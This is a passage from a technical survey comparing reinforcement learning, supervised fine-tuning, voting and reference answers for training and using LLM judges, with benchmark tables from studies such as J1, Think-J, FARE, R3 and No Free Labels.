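The advantage also depended on the number of judgments per pair. On ReasoningJudgeBench, EIS-GRPO scored 40.9% with 16 judgments, 40.7% with 24, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64. With 16 or 24, it did no better than plain GRPO with 32. The score jumped between 24 and 32 but barely changed on either side, which suggests that luck in training may account for a few points.

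### J1, EvalPlanner and distilled reasoning

Whitehouse and colleagues compared reinforcement learning more directly with DPO than with SFT. They used reinforcement learning to train J1 on the same 22,000 pairs that had been used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, with two rounds of DPO. About 17,000 of the pairs were made by garbling real users' requests. The other 5,000 are pairs of answers to mathematics problems, in which the worse answer did not reach the known solution.

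Another comparison is with versions of Llama fine-tuned on 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. This is distilled SFT, but it trained the models to solve problems rather than to judge. In the table, JudgeBench scores are consistent accuracy, and PPE Correctness scores are ordinary accuracy.

| Judge | JudgeBench, 8B | JudgeBench, 70B | PPE Correctness, 8B | PPE Correctness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
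| Llama before training | 32.3% | 48.6% | 54.7% | 65.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama (SFT) | 30.5% | 46.0% | 58.4% | 71.1% |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 30.2% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 70.2% |
| J1 (GRPO) | 42.0% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 72.9% |

At 8B parameters, J1 beats EvalPlanner by 12 points on JudgeBench and 6 on PPE Correctness. At 70B, the gaps shrink to about 3 points on both tests, possibly because a stronger starting model wrote better judgments for DPO training. A difference in prompts does not seem to explain J1's lead. EvalPlanner plans an evaluation before carrying it out. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B J1 to do the same, it scored 44.3% on JudgeBench, slightly above its usual 42.0%.

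The R1-distilled models did well on PPE Correctness, the much larger test with 12,700 pairs, where they came within 1 point of J1 at 8B and 2 points at 70B. Learning to solve problems by imitation thus gave them most of the accuracy that J1 gained from reinforcement learning on judging tasks. On JudgeBench, however, they scored below the original Llama models. Order effects may explain this, but Whitehouse and colleagues do not report how consistent the models' verdicts were.

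Consistency again explains a large part of J1's gain. The 8B Llama got 67.4% of JudgeBench right in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 55%. J1 got 63.1% and 51.4%, an average of 57%. J1's consistent accuracy was almost 10 points higher than Llama's, but its average accuracy was only about 2 points higher. On PPE Correctness, its average accuracy was more than 4 points higher. EvalPlanner-8B averaged 50.5% on JudgeBench, no better than guessing.

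To improve consistency, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. They then tried the stricter reward, given only if the judge is right in both orders. The stricter reward raised the 8B judge's consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4% on JudgeBench and from 39.1% to 43.9% on PPE Correctness, but accuracy in a single order did not improve on PPE Correctness. Unlike EIS-GRPO, the stricter reward gives no training signal to a judge that always answers "A", because that judge is never right in both orders and all its rewards are zero.

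Another J1 experiment suggests how much scores can vary by chance between training runs. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the usual reward for right ones. GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, so if every verdict is either right or wrong, the penalty should leave the advantages unchanged and make no difference to training. But the score rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a test of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions. Unless unreadable verdicts caused these changes, equivalent training runs can differ by about this much. The stricter reward's gain on JudgeBench and J1's lead over EvalPlanner at 70B are both about this size.

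### A pointwise judge from pairwise labels

A judge that sees one response at a time can't have position bias. Training one would normally require a score for each response, which is harder to obtain than a preference between two. Whitehouse and colleagues used preferences instead to train their pointwise J1, which sees each response in a separate prompt and scores it from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it gives the better response the higher score. Only the ranking counts, so scores of 7.5 and 6 get the same reward as 3 and 2, and the judge isn't taught what any particular score should mean.

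The 8B pointwise judge scored 57.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 45.4% for the best pairwise version. The comparison favors the pointwise judge because it has only one chance to be wrong about each pair. Random pointwise scores without ties would score 50%, compared with 25% for random pairwise verdicts.

Ties are the main weakness of pointwise judging, and training sharply reduced them. The untrained 8B Llama gave both responses the same score on 26.9% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 8.0% for J1. When the two scores differed, Llama ranked the better response higher 63.3% of the time and J1 62.7%. The rise in JudgeBench score from 46.3% to 57.7% therefore came from having fewer ties. On PPE Correctness, accuracy on pairs without ties rose slightly, from 57.3% to 59.4%. If each tie counts as half a success, the trained pointwise judge scores 58.5% on PPE Correctness, close to the pairwise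 judge's average of 58.8%.

### What warm-up training adds

Many developers use SFT to teach a model a basic way of reasoning about judgments, and then improve the model by reinforcement learning. RM-R1, a family of judges from 2025, was trained this way, using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for the SFT stage. Xu and colleagues found that the 32B version scored 54.3% on JudgeBench and 46.4% on ReasoningJudgeBench, close to the 7B J4R on both. But RM-R1 was wrong in both orders on only 20% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, compared with about 36% for J4R. It also wrote about 1,800 tokens per judgment on JudgeBench, while J4R wrote 270. RM-R1 seems to reason better than J4R but judge less consistently. The two also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the SFT stage.

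Huang, He and colleagues (2026) measured that effect directly in *Think-J*. Their warm-up used only 707 pairs, chosen for accurate labels, varied topics and difficulty, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, with either GRPO or a combination of DPO and SFT. The table gives RewardBench scores for the judges trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Later training | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
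|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| DPO and SFT | 79.1% | 83.2% |
| GRPO | 80.8% | 84.1% |

GRPO alone added 12.0 points and the warm-up alone added 7.7. Together they added 15.3, less than the sum, so they partly taught the same things. GRPO used about fourteen times as many pairs, so the warm-up added more per pair. The source of the examples also mattered a lot. Warm-up on 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, left the score at 68.3%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to noisy labels.

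They also compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same preference data, including the 707 warm-up pairs. Their other dataset, HH-RLHF, contains preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each cell below gives the overall RewardBench score, with the score on reasoning pairs in parentheses. The last column gives the result for GRPO or the DPO combination, whichever did better.

| Starting model and data | Label-only SFT | SFT with reasoning | GRPO or DPO |
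|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% (69.1%) | 72.2% (62.1%) | 81.1% (75.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% (47.8%) | 74.8% (62.6%) | 84.1% (77.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% (61.3%) | 79.7% (64.7%) | 82.0% (79.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% (75.8%) | 79.8% (76.1%) | 85.3% (80.4%) |

The last column has the highest score in every row. In three of the four rows, it leads SFT with reasoning by 13 to 15 points on reasoning pairs, which is more than its overall lead. This is some of the best evidence that imitation falls short on reasoning in particular. The fourth row may contain an error, because Huang and colleagues report the same five scores for SFT with reasoning as they do in another table for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

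The judge itself wrote some of the judgments used for SFT. When it got a pair right, the team kept its judgment as a positive example, and a second model that had been given the answer wrote an incorrect one. When the judge got a pair wrong, the second model wrote a correct judgment. SFT used only the correct judgments, while the DPO combination used both kinds. With Llama and HelpSteer2, adding the incorrect judgments raised the score from 74.8% to 83.2%, within a point of GRPO's 84.1%. Most of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in this experiment could therefore come from training against wrong judgments, and relatively little from fresh sampling. Xu and colleagues got much less from DPO, but their examples came from a teacher.

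Reinforcement learning did not always work well. With PPO, the Llama judge scored only 73.2%, lower than with the warm-up alone. Without the penalty for badly formatted output, a 32B judge's score fell from 90.5% to 79.4%, so some of the gain from GRPO may come from giving verdicts that a program can read.

RewardBench is also a doubtful test of reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained a discriminative reward model from Llama on HelpSteer2, and it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs without generating any text, 14 points above the GRPO judge. The same method starting from Qwen scored 61.4%. Such a large difference suggests that the pairs contain surface cues that only some models pick up.

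### Judges trained in several stages

By 2026, developers often combined SFT with reinforcement learning to train judges. They usually compared the finished judge with other teams' models, which reveals little about the effect of each method. The useful evidence comes from tests in which they removed one training stage and kept the rest.

Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge from Qwen3-VL-8B, first with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three possible verdicts.

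| Version | PandaLM test | JudgeLM test | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| All three stages | 72.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Without SFT | 68.7 | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 |
| Without GRPO | 69.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Removing SFT lowered F1 the most on all three tests, though on the JudgeLM test removing GRPO lowered it almost as much. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the basic ability to judge and the later stages refine it. The differences in agreement with the labels were smaller. Removing any one stage lowered agreement by between 1 and 3.4 points, and on FairJudge's own test, removing DPO lowered it slightly more than removing SFT did. Each stage had its own data and purpose, so removing SFT took away the examples about following rubrics as well as the training method. None of the three tests focuses on hard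 reasoning.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, changed the text that the judge imitates. They had several strong models evaluate each pair of responses separately, discuss any disagreement and settle on a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the correct verdict and trained Qwen3-14B to write the whole discussion. One example asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both responses say 16 hours. One speaker prefers the clearer explanation, another points out that the shirts all dry at the same time, and the panel calls the pair a tie.

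After SFT, the team used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and the format. They adjusted the weights during training so that rewards the judge already earned easily counted for less. The table shows each stage's results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and resists attractive style.

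| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Label-only SFT | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| SFT on one model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| SFT on panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| The same, then GRPO with fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| The same, then the team's full method | 91.3% | 87.5% |

SFT on panel discussions accounted for 11.5 of the judge's 15.3-point gain on RM-Bench, and the full reinforcement-learning method then added the other 3.8. Using discussions instead of one model's reasoning as the SFT text added about 6 points, so the choice of text mattered more for this judge than the reinforcement learning that followed. Ordinary GRPO with fixed weights brought almost no gain on RM-Bench and lowered the RewardBench score by 2 points.

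Qian and colleagues also state that judges trained only by reinforcement learning do worse than SFT judges of similar size. They base this on other teams' models, including JudgeLRM, with different starting points and data. They did not train JudgePanel with reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't show how well it would have done without SFT.

### Performance outside the training task

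The gap between the two methods was widest on a form of task the judges had not been trained on. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) used SFT and GRPO to train judges from Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that can read images. Both judges learned from the labels of six yes/no tasks, including deciding whether an image is safe and whether it matches a description. The team then tested both judges on MJ-Bench, which requires choosing the better of two images. Scores in the table are F1, averaged over the two verdicts.

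| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six training tasks | 67.3 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the image that fits a text | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| Choosing the safer image | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |

The SFT and GRPO judges performed equally well on the tasks they were trained on. On the new task of choosing the safer image, the SFT judge dropped to about chance, while the GRPO judge improved by 9 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the form of the training examples and that reinforcement learning teaches the underlying criteria.

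Their experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of reasoning first. The SFT prompts told the model to answer in one word without explanation, while the GRPO prompts told it to reason before answering. The experiment therefore compares label-only SFT with a reasoning judge, much like the comparison that weakened the evidence for JudgeLRM. The missing comparison is with an SFT judge trained on written reasoning for the same six tasks. Still, the equal scores on those tasks show that a judge can lose a great deal of flexibility without any sign of it in its usual evaluation.

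Reinforcement learning can also have side effects. After training on reasoning pairs alone, J4R fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, the test of safety and helpfulness. If the test has 221 pairs, which would fit these percentages, J4R judged 12 fewer pairs correctly. Xu and colleagues consider some loss normal when a strong general judge specializes.

Training on a mixture of data may prevent the loss. J1 was trained mostly on ordinary users' requests, and at 8B its RewardBench scores rose on safety (64.4% to 85.6%) and difficult chat (46.1% to 80.3%) as well as reasoning (74.7% to 83.9%). But J1 also started as a weak judge with much room to improve, so the mixture may not be the reason for these gains. Xu and colleagues do not report how their SFT and DPO judges did on HHH, so it is unclear whether imitation on the same reasoning pairs would have caused a larger or smaller loss.

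## Experiments in which supervised fine-tuning works

By September 2026, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct verdicts had become the dominant way to train pairwise judges, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). Even so, several teams have built strong judges with SFT alone. These judges learned either from their own correct judgments or from a much stronger teacher than the one in the J4R experiment.

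### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge without using any human preference labels. They started with 20,582 requests that people had sent to chatbots and that a model had classified as reasoning. For each request they made a pair of responses, in which the worse response was a good answer to an altered version of the request. Whitehouse and colleagues later used much the same method for J1.

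Another model, Mixtral, then wrote 15 judgments of each pair for the first round, and the latest version of the judge wrote them in later rounds. The team kept one correct judgment of each pair at random and dropped the pair if none was correct. Every round of SFT restarted from the original Llama weights, so only the training text improved from one round to the next.

Over five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). The reasoning score rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all the training requests came from the reasoning category. Training the same Llama on pairs with human labels raised the reasoning score to 86.7%.

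The way the team made the pairs probably explains the weak result. The worse response answers a slightly different question, so a judge can often reject it by comparing it with the request, without checking any of its steps. When the team instead trained the judge for one round on right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 83.0% on reasoning, which is slightly higher, as expected, than the 81.6% it scored after one round on the altered requests.

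### FARE's data and training loop

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu and colleagues point out that this way of making pairs can't produce examples for other tasks, such as finding a faulty step. It also shows the judge responses from only one model. The team, mostly the same people who made J4R, therefore gathered 2.5 million examples, over a hundred times as many, to train two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. The examples cover five tasks: choosing the better of two responses, finding a faulty step, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a response from 1 to 5.

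About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets, with labels from people or leading models. The team made the rest in two ways. For requests that require a software tool, a program put an error into a correct tool call, for instance by adding an argument that the tool doesn't accept, so the label was already known. For questions with known answers, the team sampled up to 20 responses to each from a pool of 12 models and graded them against the answer. It then paired right responses with wrong ones, or used them individually for yes/no verdicts.

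Each round of training uses new examples. FARE-8B trains on 50,000 per round, so one pass through the data takes about 50 rounds, while FARE-20B trains on 250,000 and takes about 10. The judge writes four judgments of each example, and the team keeps one correct judgment at random, if there is one.

The team then removes the critique from a fixed share of the judgments, leaving only the verdict, and changes the prompt to match. It also sorts the examples from easy to hard, starting with those that have four correct judgments and ending with those that have only one. SFT continues from the judge's current weights, and the updated judge writes the judgments for the next round. This repeated sampling makes the method closer to reinforcement learning than ordinary SFT is, though FARE-8B can be updated almost 400 times before it writes new judgments.

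FARE-20B started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, set to low reasoning effort. FARE-8B started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned it on judgments by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used this teacher only at the beginning of training. The table includes the official Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, for comparison.

| Test | 8B start | FARE-8B | Official Qwen3-8B | 20B start | FARE-20B |
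|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (consistent accuracy) | 48.3% | 55.7% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (consistent accuracy) | 40.6% | 51.1% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5% | 63.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| When2Call (tool use, consistent accuracy) | 59.7% | 80.3% | 64.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% |
| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 63.5 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

Both judges improved on every test. On JudgeBench they got only 26 and 17 more pairs right, but on ReasoningJudgeBench they got 155 and 97 more right, too many to be explained by which pairs happened to be in the test. The large gains on When2Call are less impressive because the training data included preference pairs from the makers of that test.

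Part of the improvement is in consistency, as with reinforcement learning. FARE-8B's average consistency on pairwise tests rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and FARE-20B's from 77.8% to 82.9%. On PPE Correctness, which shows each pair in one order, both judges gained only about 3 points.

ProcessBench scores are better evidence that SFT taught the judges to check reasoning, because position bias can't affect them. FARE-20B gained 10.5 points and nearly matched GPT-5's 84.6. FARE-8B gained 25 points, but it started from a very low score and beats the official Qwen3-8B by only 7 points. It also trails ActPRM-7B, a classifier that writes no text and scores 76.0, even though FARE's training data included ActPRM's step labels.

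FARE-20B was also useful for picking the best of ten answers. Llama-3.1-8B solves 24.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt, and a perfect judge choosing among ten attempts would raise this to 53.5%. FARE-20B raised it to 49.9%, compared with 29.8% for gpt-oss-20B with the same prompt.

### Verdict-only examples and easy-to-hard order

Xu and colleagues tested several shares of verdict-only examples. The pairwise columns give averages over five tests.

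| Verdict-only share | 8B, pairwise | 8B, ProcessBench | 20B, pairwise | 20B, ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 | 84.7 |

The team chose a 40% share of verdict-only examples for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B. It based these choices on the same tests it uses for its main results, so those results are probably a little too high. Apart from a slow rise in the 8B pairwise scores, the table shows no steady trend. It has no run at 0%, so it doesn't show whether verdict-only examples help at all.

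Sorting from easy to hard raised the 8B judge's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 and lowered its pairwise average from 61.5 to 61.1. The ProcessBench gain may be partly luck, because it is smaller than the spread in the table's 8B column, where scores move up and down for no obvious reason.

### FARE and judges trained by reinforcement learning

FARE-8B scored 55.7% on JudgeBench, well above J1-8B (42.0%) and RM-R1-14B (46.9%), both trained with reinforcement learning. But FARE-8B's starting model already scored 48.3%, higher than either of those judges after training. J1-8B gained more over its own starting model (9.7 points, against 7.4 for FARE-8B) and used less than a hundredth as many training examples. RM-R1 also went through SFT before reinforcement learning.

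J4R, which Xu and colleagues leave out of their comparison, is a closer match to FARE-8B. Its starting model scored almost the same as FARE-8B's on JudgeBench, and J4R finished slightly above FARE-8B, at 56.9%, after training on only about 10,000 pairs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, FARE-8B gained more (10.5 points against 7.3) and finished 6 points ahead. FARE-8B also learned four tasks that J4R did not. These results suggest that reinforcement learning improves a judge more per example, but that rejection-sampling SFT can make up for this with far more data. A proper test would require training FARE's starting models with GRPO on FARE's data, which Xu and colleagues thought would take too much compute.

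*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling SFT on counting rather than judging. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same problems and answer checker, with predictions fixed before training. GRPO beat SFT by 8 to 11 points, and sampling again over three rounds closed only about 30% of the largest gap. FARE-8B's training had many more rounds, and judging may respond differently, but the result makes it unlikely that the two methods are interchangeable on a fixed budget.

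### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that small models often learn to reason better from supervised fine-tuning on a strong model's text than from reinforcement learning, because they succeed too rarely to earn rewards. Some of the most efficient judges are trained with this kind of distillation.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 examples to train ThinkPRM, a judge that checks each step of a solution. QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher model, wrote long checks of mathematical solutions, and the team kept those whose verdict on every step matched human labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a classifier trained from the same starting model on about 90 times as many step labels. It also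 did better at choosing answers in physics and programming, though those tests had only 86 and 200 problems.

Some of ThinkPRM's improvement over its starting models comes from reaching a verdict more reliably, which has little to do with better checking. Before training, the models often went in circles, reached their length limit or solved the problem themselves instead of judging the solution. The smallest model gained more than 70 points. A thousand good examples may be enough to teach a model that already reasons well how to finish a judgment, but too few to teach a weaker model how to reason.

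Khalifa and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning. Another step checker, *GPRM* (2026), was trained with SFT and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on ProcessBench after SFT and only 74.3 after GRPO.

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) challenges reinforcement learning more directly. It fine-tuned several models on about 14,000 judgments by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those with the correct score. RM-R1 used two of the same starting models, so the table compares the finished judges on RM-Bench.

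| Starting model | Judge | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | R3 (SFT) | 82.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% | 87.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RM-R1 (with reinforcement learning) | 67.0% | 54.6% | 66.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | R3 (SFT) | 93.0% | 78.4% | 71.7% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | RM-R1 (with reinforcement learning) | 90.5% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 94.1% | 81.5% |

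R3 beats RM-R1 only in mathematics and code, the two areas where it should do worst if SFT were especially bad at teaching judges to reason. RM-R1 does better on safety. On RewardBench overall, the two 7B judges tie, and RM-R1's 14B judge leads by 0.8 points. However, the training data differed, and R3's included pairs made specifically for mathematics and code.

A student can also end up slightly better than its teacher. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 100,000 correct judgments by gpt-oss-120B in 72 languages. The student averaged 85.0% on four pairwise tests, and the teacher 84.1%. But Qwen3-14B was already close to the teacher before training, at 83.9%. Anugraha and colleagues say they chose SFT because reinforcement learning was less effective in their setting.

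### Critiques and rewards on the same problems

In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on critiques did less well than GRPO. They trained three models on 5,760 mathematical solutions, half of them correct. The SFT judges learned to imitate critiques by GPT-4o, while the GRPO judges earned rewards for giving the right verdict and finding the first wrong step. The team then tested the judges on ProcessBench and on whether they could tell if each of 1,890 new solutions was correct.

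| Starting model | New solutions: before | SFT | GRPO | ProcessBench: before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 26.6 | 24.6 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 15.3 | 27.7 | 38.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 13.7 | 21.2 | 27.1 |

SFT matched GRPO only on Mistral's verdicts, which were close to chance before training. It trailed GRPO by 6 to 13 points at finding the faulty step. GRPO's step labels came from a specialized 72-billion-parameter checker that scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, while the critiques used for SFT came from GPT-4o, which scores 61.9. Better labels may therefore explain some of GRPO's lead.

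GRPO also made the judges too strict. The Qwen judge accepted only 8% of wrong solutions after GRPO, compared with 29% after SFT, but it rejected 43% of correct ones, compared with 33% after SFT. Which judge is better depends on whether accepting a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

### Conditions for success

Supervised fine-tuning has worked best when the training text came from the judge itself or from a strong reasoning model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a strong judge's reasoning was essential for training an effective reasoning judge.

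Checking the verdicts in that text matters too, and checking every step works better than checking only the final verdict. Khalifa and colleagues found that step-checked examples produced a clearly better judge, even though there were half as many. ThinkPRM's training solutions had about eight labeled steps each, so random verdicts would pass the full check about once in 256 tries.

Judges usually need to learn to reason before giving a verdict. When Anugraha and colleagues removed the reasoning from R3's training text, a judge built from Qwen3-14B fell from 83.5% to 71.2% on RM-Bench, below the 81.5% that Qwen3-14B scored before fine-tuning. FARE-8B is an exception. When Xu and colleagues told it to skip the critique, its JudgeBench score rose from 55.7% to 60.0% and its ProcessBench score barely changed, perhaps because its critiques were too unreliable to help. FARE-20B, which started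 from a reasoning model, fell from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench without its reasoning.

Variety in the training data also matters. R3 drew its training examples from 45 sources and selected them to cover many topics. With randomly selected examples, the RM-Bench score was 77.0% instead of 83.5%, again lower than before training. Narrow training data may therefore have hurt the SFT judge in the J4R experiment, on top of its weak teacher.

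## Experiments that give the judge votes, reference answers, rubrics or code

When a judge assesses material, a developer can also have it do so several times and take a vote, or give it a correct reference answer, a list of criteria or a way to run code. In the experiments so far, voting removed random mistakes, and reference answers helped most on questions the judge could not answer itself. Code helped where a program could do the checking, but only after the judge had learned to use it.

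### Votes

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a developer samples several judgments of the same input and uses the most common verdict. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of judging a certain pair of responses correctly each time. The majority of 5 votes is then right 68% of the time, and the majority of 31 votes about 87%. If the chance is only 40%, the figures are 32% and 13%, so voting makes the judge less accurate on that pair.

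Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore gain very different amounts from voting. Suppose one judge has a 70% chance of being right on each of 80% of the pairs, and a 10% chance on each of the rest. It would score 58% with one vote and 80% with unlimited votes. A second judge has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60% of the pairs, and a 5% chance on each of the rest. It would score 59% with one vote and only 60% with unlimited votes, because it makes nearly the same mistakes every time.

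Xu and colleagues used votes to compare J4R, their 7-billion-parameter judge, with larger judges using equal compute. They estimated the compute for a judgment as $2MT$, where $M$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens the judge writes. By this measure, one judgment by RM-R1-32B, which is larger and writes much more, takes as much compute as 30 by J4R. The table gives consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, where J4R scores 56.9% with one vote.

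| Larger judge | Its score with one vote | J4R votes at equal cost | J4R's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-14B | 50.3% | 2 | 57.9% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 54.6% | 4 | 62.0% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 46.9% | 9 | 64.1% |
| RM-R1-14B | 46.9% | 12 | 64.5% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 48.6% | 15 | 64.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3% | 30 | 64.9% |

J4R wins every comparison, but the larger judges were tested without voting, which would probably have raised their scores too. Most of J4R's gain from voting came from the first few votes, and going from 9 votes to 30 added less than a point.

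The gain may also have little to do with better judgment. J4R's ordinary accuracy on JudgeBench was 66.3% with one vote, and its consistent accuracy after 30 votes is still below that, so the whole gain could come from verdicts that no longer change with the order of the responses. Voting has a larger effect on consistent accuracy than on ordinary accuracy. A judge with a 70% chance of being right in each order gets both orders right 49% of the time with one vote and about 98% of the time with 31.

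Voting helped J1 less on PPE Correctness, which is scored by ordinary accuracy. With 32 votes, Whitehouse and colleagues raised the 70B judge from 72.9% to 73.7% and the 8B judge from 59.2% to 61.9%. The 8B judge gained 6.6 points in mathematics and at most 2.5 in any of the other four areas. The single judgments used as the baseline came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Such a judgment is probably closer to the majority verdict than a random sample is, so voting can improve on it less.

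Different models may make different mistakes, so a panel of them can remove some errors that one model would repeat. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites an earlier study in which researchers pooled three models' grades on German exam scripts. The pooled grades agreed with expert marks more closely than the best single model's grades did, by up to 0.15 in quadratic weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements.

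Voting also does nothing to estimate the errors that remain, which is a criticism that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes of it. A developer who only wants to know a model's average accuracy can correct for them. Suppose the judge approves a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is $a$, the judge approves a share $q = at + (1-a)f$ of its answers, so

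$$a = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

For example, if a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an approval rate of 60% implies that 50% of the answers are correct. But the developer needs labeled answers to estimate the first two rates, $t$ and $f$. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this general kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

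### Reference answers

Voting did not make judges reliable on questions they could not answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges, taking the majority of five votes from each judge for every judgment. The judges graded answers to 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. One of the finance questions concerns a two-year telephone lease that begins in April, with payments of 3,000, 9,000 and 9,000 dollars. The total is spread evenly over the lease at 10,500 dollars a year, so the expense for the nine months to December is 7,875 dollars, even though the company has paid only 3,000 by then. A judge that doesn't apply this accounting rule could easily accept 3,000 as the answer.

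Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response right or wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses without a clear majority, then paired right responses with wrong ones. Each judge evaluated each pair with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table gives kappa with the human labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

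| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

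Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with people much less on questions it had answered wrongly. Giving the judge a human-written answer restored most of the agreement, so although those questions may be harder to grade, that can't be the main reason for the drop. Some of the improvement may come from the labels, since the people who marked the responses had the same reference answers.

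A judge's own answer helped on questions it could answer and usually hurt on the others, so the common advice to have a judge solve the problem first has limits. The GPT-4-written reference answers that come with MT-Bench are also unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

A wrong reference answer can be worse than no reference. The team edited the human-written answers to introduce an error and tested all five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with the correct human-written answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the altered answers. An answer to an unrelated question was no worse than having no reference, with a kappa of 0.50. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed they were correct, gave 0.61. Having people check a model's answers may therefore be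 nearly as good as having them write answers from scratch, and it takes less work.

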